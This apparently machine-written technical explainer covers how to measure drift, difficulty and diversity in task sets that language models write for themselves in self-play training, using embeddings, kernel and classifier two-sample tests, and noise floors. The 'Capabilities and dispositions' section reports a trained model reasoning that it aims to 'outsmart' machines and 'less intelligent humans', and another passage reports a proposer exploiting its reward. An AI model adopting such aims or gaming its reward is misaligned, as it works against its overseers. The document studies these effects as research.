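# Measuring how self-generated training tasks change: drift, difficulty and diversity

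## The self-training loop and the task sets it produces

In self-play training methods, a language model writes its own practice tasks, attempts them and learns from the results. The name comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against versions of themselves. The main attraction for language models is that they can keep training without exercises written by experts, who need a long time to write good ones with reliable answers.

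In each training iteration, a proposer writes tasks, a gate filters them, and a solver attempts the tasks that pass and learns from the outcome. The proposer (some papers say "challenger") and the solver may be two separate models or one model under two different prompts. Each iteration produces a set of tasks, and these sets change from one iteration to the next. Much of that change is intended, but some may reflect an unintended change in the model's stable tendencies, which benchmark scores might not reveal. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the tasks are produced.

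### One iteration of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single base model and no training data. It makes two copies of the model, one as proposer and one as solver, and restricts its main experiments to mathematics.

An iteration opens with the proposer's training, during which the solver stays fixed. A prompt asks the proposer for a new competition-style problem, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it. The solver then answers each question ten times. Its most common answer becomes the label for that question, and the share of the ten answers that match the label is the agreement rate, p̂. The proposer's reward for the question is

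r = 1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

Ten matching answers give a reward of 0, five give the maximum of 1, and six give 0.8. The training code then reduces the reward for repetition. It groups questions in the same batch whose wording overlaps heavily, using BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that its group takes up. A reward of 0.8 drops to 0.55 if the question's group makes up a quarter of the batch. Questions are compared only within the current batch, so the proposer is not penalized for repeating a question from an earlier iteration.

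The update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average of its group and makes the better outputs more likely. After five of these training steps, the proposer stops training and writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the gate keeps a question only if three to seven of the answers match the majority. Questions with more than seven matches are too easy to teach the solver much, and fewer than three matches often means that the question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that its label is unreliable. The solver then trains for fifteen steps on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. The next iteration starts from the improved solver.

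The reward peaks at one half because the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, p̂(1 − p̂), is largest at p̂ = ½. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this variance, divided by 2β², gives a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and an optimal one, where β sets how strongly training preserves randomness in the answers. Higher variance therefore guarantees more room to learn. But the solver here is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote, so the argument applies to how much it can improve at matching that vote, whether or not the vote is correct.

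That qualification matters for every difficulty figure from such a loop, because the agreement rate differs from the pass rate, the share of attempts that an outside check marks correct. If a solver gives the same wrong answer to a question in seven of ten attempts, the agreement rate is 0.7 and the pass rate is at most 0.3. R-Zero's gate lets that question through with the wrong answer as its label.

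### Absolute Zero and other sources of feedback

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the vote by restricting the tasks to code. Each task comes from a short Python program, an input and the output the program returns. The solver has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that yields a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples and a short description. Running the code checks the answer. When the solver has to find an input, any input that produces the required output counts.

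The gate also differs. It runs each proposed program to check that it returns something without an error, rejects programs that use certain sensitive modules, and runs the program twice to check that it gives the same result. It applies no difficulty band. Every valid task enters a buffer of past tasks, even if it earned the proposer no reward.

Absolute Zero controls task difficulty only through the reward. The solver attempts each task several times (eight, in the published settings), and the proposer receives 1 minus the pass rate, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one that it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still occasionally solve, whereas R-Zero's reward peaks at intermediate difficulty. A drop in solve rates that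 would overshoot R-Zero's target can be what Absolute Zero's reward favors.

Absolute Zero also uses one model as both proposer and solver, so training the solver changes the proposer too. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues switched off the proposer's reward and trained only the solver role. The average benchmark score fell modestly, from 46.8 to 45.4. The proposer still changed during that run because it shared the solver's weights. In R-Zero, the solver can influence the proposer only through the answers that determine the proposer's reward.

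Later systems vary the feedback further. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats the verifier, which provides the feedback, as a third role alongside the proposer and solver. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge model scores the answers, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the average score. In *SCOPE* (2026), a frozen copy of the base model writes a marking scheme for each task from a source document. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists more variants, including SPICE, which generates both questions and reference answers from documents. Difficulty in these loops is relative to a judge or a document, so comparisons between iterations depend on how reliable that judge or document is.

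### Proposed, admitted and trained-on tasks

"The tasks of iteration three" can mean three different sets of tasks. The proposed set is everything the proposer wrote, which in R-Zero is the pool of 8,000 questions. The admitted set is the tasks that passed the gate. The batches the solver trains on may differ from both.

The admitted set can change completely while the proposed set stays the same. Suppose a proposer always writes half its questions on two-digit multiplication and half on three-digit multiplication. At first, the solver's most common answer appears five times in ten on the two-digit questions and two times in ten on the three-digit ones, so R-Zero's gate admits only the two-digit half. After some training, all ten answers match on the two-digit questions and five in ten match on the three-digit ones, so the gate admits only the three-digit half.

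By contrast, replaying old tasks makes a comparison of training batches understate how much the new questions have changed. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) build on R-Zero and draw 30% of each iteration's training set from a memory of past questions, to keep the solver from losing skills it has already learned. In Absolute Zero, the share of old tasks varies because the program fills a batch from the buffer whenever the proposer writes too few valid tasks, so more formatting errors can mean more old tasks in training. Replay also affects difficulty. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that old tasks were written for a weaker solver and may be too easy for the current one.

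The training batches show what the solver learned from. The proposed set is better evidence of the proposer's own tendencies, because the gate has not yet filtered it, but earlier tasks can also shape this set. Absolute Zero, for instance, shows the proposer six past tasks as examples when it asks for a new program, so the contents of the buffer influence what the proposer writes.

### Moved, harder, more varied

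Each task set can be compared by whether it has drifted, how hard it is and how varied it is. These properties don't always change together. For example, a proposer that replaces small numbers with large ones writes harder questions on the same subject. If it stops writing geometry questions, the set becomes less varied, but the remaining questions may be no harder than before.

Movement and variety both require some way to say how alike two tasks are. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a separate model, the encoder, computes for each task so that similar tasks get similar vectors. A common measure of likeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

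cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With an embedding, a task set becomes a cloud of points, and one can ask whether the cloud has shifted or shrunk. Both sets have to go through the same encoder, or the positions mean nothing in relation to each other.

The encoder determines which questions count as similar. Consider one question about a farm with 20 chickens and rabbits that have 56 legs between them, and another about a car park with 20 motorcycles and cars that have 56 wheels. The mathematics is identical (12 of the first kind, 8 of the second), but an encoder that responds to wording may place the two questions far apart. Li and colleagues, who use a pair of this kind as their illustration, have a code-writing model turn each question into a short Python function with neutral variables in place of the concrete nouns,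 and then embed the function. This places the two questions close together. If a proposer went from farms to car parks, the first embedding would show movement because the wording changed, while the second would show almost none because the mathematics stayed the same.

Models also write different tasks before any self-training. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each without example tasks and placed the queries in a shared embedding space. They found that the distributions differed markedly between models, and they attribute this to pretraining. Since runs do not start from a neutral task distribution, the sensible baseline is the same model at an earlier iteration.

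### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, such as solving pairs of linear equations. A disposition is a stable tendency in how it behaves across situations, such as presenting its guesses as checked results. A model can acquire this disposition without getting better or worse at algebra.

Tasks can carry traces of both, and the traces are easy to misread. Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model with their method. At step 132, in its reasoning before writing a task, the model gave its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They named this an "uh-oh moment" and called for oversight of such systems. The sentence is unpleasant, but it is not very far from the model's instructions, which were to write a difficult puzzle for a test subject, under a reward that rose as the solver failed more often. One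 sentence cannot establish a stable tendency. That would require knowing how often such remarks occur over many tasks, how often the same model made them before training, and whether anything similar appears when the model is doing other work.

### Why a shift is ambiguous

A working curriculum should change as the solver improves. Once the solver in R-Zero has mastered a kind of question, its ten answers agree, the proposer's reward for that question falls to zero and the gate excludes it. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the solver improves but the proposer does not keep pace. The tasks then contain too little structure for the solver to learn from, and the loop tends towards trivial data. If the admitted set looked the same after five iterations, there would be reason to suspect that learning had stalled. Even a large change in the tasks therefore proves nothing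 by itself about dispositions.

A measured shift can have at least five causes. One is always chance, because a proposer samples its output, so two sets from the same frozen proposer will differ somewhat. The second is a better solver, which can change the training tasks even when the proposer stays the same: *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) keeps the task generator frozen but gives exponentially more weight to the tasks that most challenge the current solver, so the target distribution changes as the solver does. The third is the gate, which filters tasks and can also discourage the proposer from producing bad ones. Without the quality checks in *SCOPE*, the proposer fell back on generic tasks unrelated to the source document and exploited the reward. The fourth is the reward. *J-Zero* warns that rewarding difficulty alone may lead to near-duplicates or malformed tasks, and *Toward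 Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes how a proposer can control difficulty through one narrow parameter and neglect the variety that the solver needs. The reward itself can also change. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reset their target for problem structure after each iteration, using the newest problems of medium difficulty. Finally, the proposer may have acquired new tendencies that would also appear outside the loop, which only tests beyond the task set can confirm.

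## Measuring how far two task sets differ

A statistic can detect only the changes that the representation of the tasks preserves. If each task is represented only by its topic label, a proposer can rewrite every question within its topic and the comparison will show no change. The representation therefore has to be chosen before the formula.

### Embedding the question or its solution

The simplest option is to embed the question as written. The resulting vector can change with the question's subject, phrasing, length or story. Li and colleagues give three questions from a generated question bank that all ask how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. They differ only in wording, with openings such as "Find the number of ways" and "How many ways can you".

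Skill-aware measurement is their name for embedding the solution code instead. The code-writing model works with its randomness switched off and under strict instructions: put every number into the function's arguments, call the unknowns x, y and z, and add no comments. For the problem with 20 chickens and rabbits and 56 legs, the function takes n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 56, solves

x + y = n₁ and 2x + 4y = n₂

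and returns y, the number of rabbits. The car-park problem leads to the same two equations.

This representation also misses some differences, the first being the size of the numbers. Another group of near-duplicate questions in the question bank asks for the smallest positive n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, respectively. The answer for 3, 4 and 5 is 3, which is obvious, while the answer for 3, 5 and 7 is 54, which takes some searching. The two functions differ only in their constants, so if a proposer made its questions harder by changing constants, the measured difference would be very small.

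The comparison can also miss a proposer's drift towards badly posed questions, because the instructions tell the code-writing model to infer the most likely meaning of a garbled question and never to complain. In one example in its prompt, a question about distance and time contains a stray voltage, and the sample answer ignores the voltage and divides distance by time.

The method deliberately removes a task's story. This helps when measuring which skills the solver practices, but it is a weakness when looking for traces of a changed disposition, which would most likely appear in tone, characters and purpose. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not carry over to domains that are hard to formalize. For example, a request for advice on a moral dilemma has no solver function.

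It makes sense to compute both embeddings and compare the results. If only the text embeddings move, someone should read a sample of the questions to see how the wording or stories have changed. If both move, the proposer's questions probably require different skills.

### Distances between two clouds of points

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the embeddings of one task set and y₁, …, yₘ those of another. To show how the statistics differ, suppose the encoder maps each task to a single number, with half of the early tasks at −1, half at +1, and all of the later tasks at 0.

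The centroid shift is the distance between the two averages,

‖x̄ − ȳ‖

The difference between the two sets' averages takes little compute and detects when tasks shift overall in one direction. In the toy case it is zero because both sets average 0, even though every task has moved. It misses any change that balances out around the middle, such as when a proposer stops generating tasks at both extremes.

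The Fréchet distance adds the spread of each cloud. With μ for the mean, Σ for the covariance matrix (the table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together) and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, its square is

‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2(Σ_XΣ_Y)^½)

In one dimension this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The toy case gives 0 + (1 − 0)² = 1, so the change shows up. But the Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances. If the later tasks followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their distance from the two clumps at −1 and +1 would be zero. Estimating the distance also takes many tasks, because a covariance matrix for 1,024 coordinates has 524,800 distinct entries.

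Changing the encoder can reverse the conclusion one would draw from a Fréchet distance. Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, measured the distance between real and synthetic images on five datasets and correlated it with the best score of classifiers trained on the synthetic images. The correlation should be negative, because more distant images should train worse classifiers. It was −0.96 with one encoder, 0.11 with another and 0.52 with a third. Five datasets are too few to make any one of these correlations reliable, and the study used images rather than training tasks, but only the encoder differed between the three results.

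Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap in average value that any function f from a restricted class can produce between the two distributions:

MMD(P, Q) = sup_f ( E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] )

The restriction keeps f from taking arbitrarily large values, and a kernel k(x, y), which scores the similarity of two points, determines the class. Nobody has to search for f in practice. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, which uses only pairwise similarities:

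1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i≠i′} k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ_{j≠j′} k(yⱼ, yⱼ′) − 2/(nm) · Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The estimated difference between two task sets is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. When both sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average, so the estimate can be slightly negative.

The usual kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where the width σ sets how far apart two tasks can be and still count as similar. The Gaussian is a "characteristic" kernel. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that such kernels make the class of functions rich enough to separate any two distributions. This guarantee applies to the distributions themselves, but with a finite number of tasks, the width matters a great deal. In the toy case, the squared MMD is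 0.35 at σ = 1 and 0.00007 at σ = 10. With a very wide kernel, the squared MMD approaches the squared centroid shift divided by σ², so the test again misses any difference that the centroid misses. With a very narrow kernel, each task counts as similar only to itself, and real differences become hard to distinguish from noise.

A common rule sets the kernel width σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which is convenient but not always best. If a training loop recalculates σ for each pair of iterations, each comparison uses a different kernel, and *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels. It is safer to choose σ on the first iteration and keep it. Averaging over several widths fixed in advance is another option.

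The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points would have to travel to turn one cloud into the other. On a line the calculation is easy: for two sets of n tasks, sort both, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and average the squared gaps,

W₂² = (1/n) Σᵢ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎)²

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares two clouds of vectors by projecting both onto many random directions, averaging W₂² across them and taking the square root. In the toy case every task moves by 1, so the distance is 1. It is about 0.64 between the two clumps and the bell curve, where the Fréchet distance was zero. However, random projection dilutes a shift that lies in a single direction. If a whole cloud in d dimensions shifts by a distance δ, the squared shift along a random projection is only δ²/d on average. With 1,024 coordinates, a shift of 0.32 gives a sliced distance of 0.01.

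### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

All of these distances come in units that mean little by themselves. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, recommend a test whose result is a percentage. Label the tasks of one iteration 0 and an equal number from the other iteration 1, shuffle them together, and split them into a training part and a held-out part. Train a classifier to predict the label, then record its accuracy on the n_te held-out tasks:

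t = (number of correct predictions) / n_te

If the two iterations have the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so t should be near ½. In that case, for large n_te, t follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n_te), which gives a p-value.

The classifier learns which features separate the sets. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on conference papers from different areas of machine learning. On all five pairs of areas, with between 138 and 394 test examples, a small neural network detected the difference at a rate of 1.00. The full version of MMD detected it at rates between 0.88 and 1.00, and a faster approximate version at rates between 0.24 and 0.97. When both samples came from the same area, the network wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

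The held-out tasks that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence are the most typical of the change. Reading twenty of them is often the quickest way to learn what has changed. It is also a necessary check, because a superficial difference can be enough to separate the two sets. If the proposer has begun to end each question with an instruction about rounding, accuracy can approach 100% even though the questions are otherwise the same.

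A classifier can also miss a real difference because it is too simple or had too few examples to learn from. A more flexible classifier needs more tasks for training, which leaves fewer for the held-out set. An accuracy near one half therefore shows only that this classifier, with this much data, could not separate the sets.

### Nearest-neighbor novelty

The measures so far compare whole distributions. Novelty looks at individual tasks: is there anything like this one in the history? With H for the set of all earlier tasks, d for a distance between embeddings and τ for a threshold, the novelty rate is

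(1/m) Σⱼ 1[ min_{x∈H} d(yⱼ, x) > τ ]

which is the share of new tasks that lie farther than τ from every earlier one. Li and colleagues build a related quantity into training. They keep a memory bank of earlier embeddings and penalize a new question if its highest cosine similarity to any entry passes 0.5, or if its average similarity to the whole bank passes 0.25. The maximum catches copies. The average catches a question that copies nothing in particular but sits in a region that the proposer has already covered thoroughly.

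The bank holds only questions that passed the difficulty filter, so an idea rejected in iteration two counts as new if the proposer repeats it in iteration four. Novelty relative to the bank therefore differs from novelty relative to everything the proposer has written.

Novelty rates also fall as the history of earlier tasks grows, even if the proposer does not change. If a frozen proposer draws 500 tasks per iteration from 1,000 equally likely types, about 61% of its tasks in the second iteration belong to a type that has not come up before. By the fifth iteration, with 2,000 earlier tasks on record, the figure is about 14%. Comparing each iteration with a fixed-size random sample of the history removes this effect.

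The measure also misses kinds of tasks that disappear. If a proposer stops writing geometry tasks and continues with algebra as before, each new task has close neighbors in the history, so novelty is near zero. The reverse calculation, the share of old tasks with no new task nearby, detects the missing geometry.

Because a threshold on cosine similarity is somewhat arbitrary, Li and colleagues also use GPT-4o to check for duplicates. It receives each new question with its three nearest neighbors from the bank and decides whether the question duplicates any of them. The prompt defines duplicates so broadly that two problems count if both use the quadratic formula, and it tells GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. A high duplicate rate therefore does not mean that most questions are copies. Changes in the rate between iterations are more informative, as long as the judge model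 and the prompt stay the same.

### Comparing topic shares

Sometimes a coarser picture is enough. If a classifier or a person gives each task one of K topics, each iteration becomes a list of shares. Let p₁, …, p_K be the old shares and q₁, …, q_K the new ones. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes,

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

and it equals the smallest fraction of tasks that would have to switch topic to turn one list into the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each list with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2,

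JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

and runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. The population stability index, which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the ones behind a credit model, is

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Suppose a proposer's tasks are at first 40% algebra, 30% number theory, 20% geometry and 10% probability, and later 55% algebra, 25% number theory, 15% geometry and 5% probability. The total variation is ½(0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.15, so 15% of the tasks have in effect moved to algebra. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.013. The stability index is 0.048 + 0.009 + 0.014 + 0.035, or about 0.11. This is a moderate shift by the usual rule of thumb in credit scoring, where a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major shift.

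Number theory, geometry and probability each lost five percentage points, so they contribute equally to the total variation. In the stability index, probability contributes almost four times as much as number theory because its share halved. This makes the index useful when the main worry is losing a rare topic. However, the index becomes infinite if a topic disappears completely, while total variation and Jensen-Shannon stay finite. The usual fix is to add a small constant to empty topics, but the result then depends on the constant.

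The example also connects the histogram to the classifier test. The best possible accuracy for telling two distributions apart is ½ + TV/2, which is 57.5% here. A classifier that uses only the topic reaches this accuracy by labeling every algebra question new and everything else old, which is correct for 55% of the new tasks and 60% of the old ones. An accuracy well above 57.5% on the full embeddings would mean that something within the topics has changed as well.

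### Noise floors and permutation tests

Sampling alone makes two task sets differ, so a measured distance needs a reference value. The easiest way to get one is to split the tasks from a single iteration randomly in half, measure the distance between the halves, and repeat this many times. The results show how large a distance to expect from chance.

Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025), in *VIBE*, a benchmark for software that searches large collections of embeddings, publish such a reference next to every distance. They compared the stored vectors of eight datasets with the search queries for each, and also compared two samples of stored vectors with each other. For three of the datasets the figures were:

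| Dataset | Comparison | MMD (several widths) | Fréchet | Sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotpotqa-harrier | stored vs. stored | 0.0022 | 0.0380 | 0.0004 |
| | stored vs. queries | 0.2084 | 0.5322 | 0.0176 |
| cqadupstack-muvera | stored vs. stored | 0.0011 | 6.1337 | 0.0075 |
| | stored vs. queries | 0.2335 | 47.3362 | 0.5478 |
| llama | stored vs. stored | 0.0014 | 0.1931 | 0.0107 |
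| | stored vs. queries | 0.8017 | 32.7253 | 2.7928 |

The cqadupstack-muvera dataset has the largest Fréchet distance of the eight, at 47. But two samples of the same stored vectors from that dataset already differ by 6, so the shift is only about 8 times the noise floor, the smallest ratio of the eight. For llama the ratio is about 170. The raw distances partly reflect the scale of the vectors, which can differ because the datasets use different encoders. Changing encoders halfway through a training run would likewise make distances from before and after the change hard to compare.

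The noise floor, which is the distance between random splits of the same set, can be high. *Gen-Fab* (Azimi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fréchet distance of about 7,266 between its training and test images of tiny optical structures on chips. Random splits of the training images differ by 1,913, and random splits of the test images by 1,266. The shift is therefore real, but at four to six times the noise floor, it is much less dramatic than the raw distance suggests.

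Sample size also affects the floor. For the centroid shift, the expected squared distance between two sets from the same distribution is tr(Σ)·(1/n + 1/m). If tr(Σ) is 0.5, two sets of 500 tasks will typically lie about 0.045 apart, and two sets of 50 about 0.14 apart. Fréchet and sliced Wasserstein distances also shrink as samples grow. In R-Zero, the gate rejects a varying number of questions, so the admitted set can change size between iterations, and a smaller set alone may look like drift. Drawing the same number of tasks from each iteration before measuring avoids this problem. Each random half should also contain that number of tasks, because smaller halves will make the floor too high.

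A permutation test turns the same idea into a p-value. Pool the tasks of both iterations, shuffle the iteration labels, recalculate the distance, and repeat. If the iterations do not differ, the labels carry no information, and the observed distance should look like one of the shuffled ones. In the form that *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses for genetic data,

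p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Adding one to both counts includes the actual arrangement among the possible arrangements, so p is never exactly zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. The method works with any of the distances above. It can be slow for MMD, because each shuffle takes time proportional to the square of the number of tasks, and two R-Zero pools of 8,000 questions contain about 128 million pairs. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022) describes a variant that splits the sample and needs no shuffling, but is slightly less sensitive.

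The shuffle assumes that tasks are interchangeable, and self-play can break that assumption. In Absolute Zero, for instance, new tasks may resemble each other if their prompts contained the same past tasks as examples. If an iteration contains 50 families of ten near-copies, it has closer to 50 independent tasks than 500, and shuffling single tasks will make chance differences look significant. It is better to shuffle whole families. Generating a second batch from the same saved proposer under the same conditions also gives a more realistic noise floor than splitting one batch in half.

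### Significant but small

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, and a training loop can produce as much data as anyone wants, so even a very small difference can be significant. With two R-Zero pools and half of the 16,000 questions held out for the classifier test, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.56 percentage points, and anything above 50.9% is significant at the 5% level. An accuracy of 51% is therefore significant, but it is compatible with a total variation of only 0.02. That is the effect of one question in fifty changing topic, which is too small to justify rebuilding a training run.

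Small samples have the opposite problem. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power of their test, meaning the probability that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the significance level is α, the power is

Φ( (ε√n_te − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the four-topic example ε is at most 0.075. With 100 held-out tasks the test would detect the shift 44% of the time, and with 400 tasks 91%.

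Rules of thumb do not adjust for sample size. With 100 tasks per iteration and four topics, the stability index between two sets from the same proposer averages about 0.06 and passes the "moderate" threshold of 0.1 roughly one time in six, so the example's value of 0.11 would not be unusual. With 8,000 tasks per iteration, the average due to chance is below 0.001, and a value of 0.11 would be strong evidence that the proposer has changed. A useful report of drift therefore gives the distance, the noise floor at the same sample size, the number of tasks and, optionally, the p-value. Dividing the distance by the noise floor, as in the comparison of Fréchet distances above, is helpful for sets of equal size but misleading otherwise, because larger samples lower the floor and so raise the ratio.

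### The previous iteration or a fixed anchor

The remaining choice is whether to compare each iteration with the previous one or with an anchor set, such as the tasks the proposer wrote before any training. The first comparison measures how fast the tasks are currently changing and the second measures how far they have moved from the anchor, so the two can give completely different results.

Suppose the four-topic shift happens in five equal steps, with algebra gaining three percentage points each time and each of the other topics losing one. Each step has a total variation of 0.03 and a stability index between 0.004 and 0.005. With 400 held-out tasks, the classifier test would detect a single step only about 15% of the time. An alarm that compares consecutive iterations will probably never go off, while the distance from the anchor grows to 0.15, which the same test detects 91% of the time.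 Such steps can occur without a cause that pushes in one direction, because repeated sampling can lose rare topics by chance.

The distances for each step do not always add up to the total distance from the anchor. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the total can never exceed the sum of the steps, and here both are 0.15. The stability index does not obey the inequality, and its five steps add up to about 0.02, about a fifth of the 0.11 that a direct comparison with the anchor gives.

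A cycling proposer produces the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues trace such cycling to R-Zero's repetition penalty, which covers only the current batch. In an extreme case the proposer writes only algebra in the first iteration, only geometry in the second and only number theory in the third, then starts again. Total variation for this proposer and for the one that drifts steadily would look like this, with the first iteration as the anchor:

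| Iteration | Steady drift, from previous | Steady drift, from anchor | Cycling, from previous | Cycling, from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing consecutive iterations makes every set from the cycling proposer look entirely new. Distance from the anchor shows the repetition only in iteration four, when the cycle returns to its start. In iterations five and six, that distance is back at its maximum, although the proposer has written these kinds of questions before. Novelty against the full history works better because it stays at zero from iteration four onwards.

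With only a few iterations, calculating the distance between every pair takes little compute, and the results can be arranged in a grid. Under steady drift, distances grow with the gap between iterations. Under a cycle of length three, distances are small between iterations that are three apart. A single abrupt change, perhaps from a new prompt or a bug fix, produces two blocks of small distances, one for the iterations before the change and one for those after it, with large distances elsewhere.

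Some measures also stop registering drift once the tasks are far from the anchor. Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 when an iteration shares no topics with the anchor, so it cannot register any further movement. MMD with a Gaussian kernel levels off in a similar way, while the centroid shift and the Fréchet and Wasserstein distances can keep growing as long as the embeddings can move farther away. A proposer that has moved far from its starting point needs a second, later anchor in addition to the first.

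## Measuring diversity within a task set

A task set can move far from the anchor without becoming less varied, or it can narrow to a few kinds of question. Distances between sets do not distinguish these cases, so diversity needs its own measure, calculated within one set.

Diversity can fall because the proposer drops a topic, one topic comes to dominate, or the topics become more alike. These changes reduce, respectively, what Su, Wegmann and colleagues call variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are) in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). In the four-topic example, where algebra grew from 40% to 55% of the tasks, only the balance changed. A single score usually mixes the components. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures, and none of them responded to one component alone.

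### Repeated words

The simplest measures count repeated phrases. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

"Find the sum of 3 and 5" and "Find the sum of 4 and 9" each contain six two-word sequences. Three occur in both questions, so the twelve sequences include nine different ones, and distinct-2 is 9/12, or 0.75.

Self-BLEU compares whole questions. BLEU, the word-overlap score in R-Zero's repetition penalty, measures how many of a text's n-grams (usually up to four words long) also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each question in turn, uses all the others as references, and averages the results:

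Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all xⱼ with j ≠ i)

A high Self-BLEU means a set is repetitive, and a high distinct-n means it is varied. Both scores also depend on the size of the set. As a set grows, common phrases recur, which lowers distinct-n, and each question has more references to overlap with, which raises Self-BLEU.

Both measures also depend only on wording. The farm and car-park problems from earlier share few phrases, so they count as varied, although the mathematics is identical. Problems that differ mathematically can also count as similar. "How many ways can 5 people sit in a row?" and "How many ways can 5 people sit in a circle?" differ by one word, but the answers are 120 and 24, and the second question needs an extra idea.

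### Average distances

Embeddings allow a comparison by meaning. The most common measure built on them is the mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of tasks. Another option is the spread around the centroid,

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

If every embedding has length 1, the spread and the mean pairwise distance are almost the same measure. The spread equals 1 − ‖x̄‖², and so does the mean pairwise distance if the average includes each task's zero distance to itself. Both therefore depend only on the length of the average vector, x̄.

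The mean pairwise distance discards a lot of information about a task set. Suppose one set has 1,000 different questions, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.3. A second set also has 1,000 entries, but they are copies of four unrelated questions, in proportions of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Both sets have a mean pairwise distance of about 0.70.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, found a real case of this among models that generate molecules. One model was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity, but its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and it was the least diverse by the Vendi Score.

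The average also levels off as the number of topics grows. With k equally common, unrelated topics, it is 1 − 1/k, so going from two topics to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94.

Su and colleagues tested such measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied one component at a time over five levels and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. The average rank correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half as high on this text as on simulated data, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which first links the embedded texts into a network, did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. For detecting a change in the number of categories, they recommend measures such as the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbor. The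 benchmark checks only the order of the sets, so it doesn't show how large a change in any score would matter for training.

### Coverage of a fixed partition

Another approach divides the embedding space into cells and counts the tasks in each. Prism, a training method from *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), does this. Before training, Prism embeds about 12,500 competition problems from the MATH collection and groups them into 128 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places cluster centers so that each problem lies close to one. The centers then stay fixed, and each new question belongs to the cell with the nearest center.

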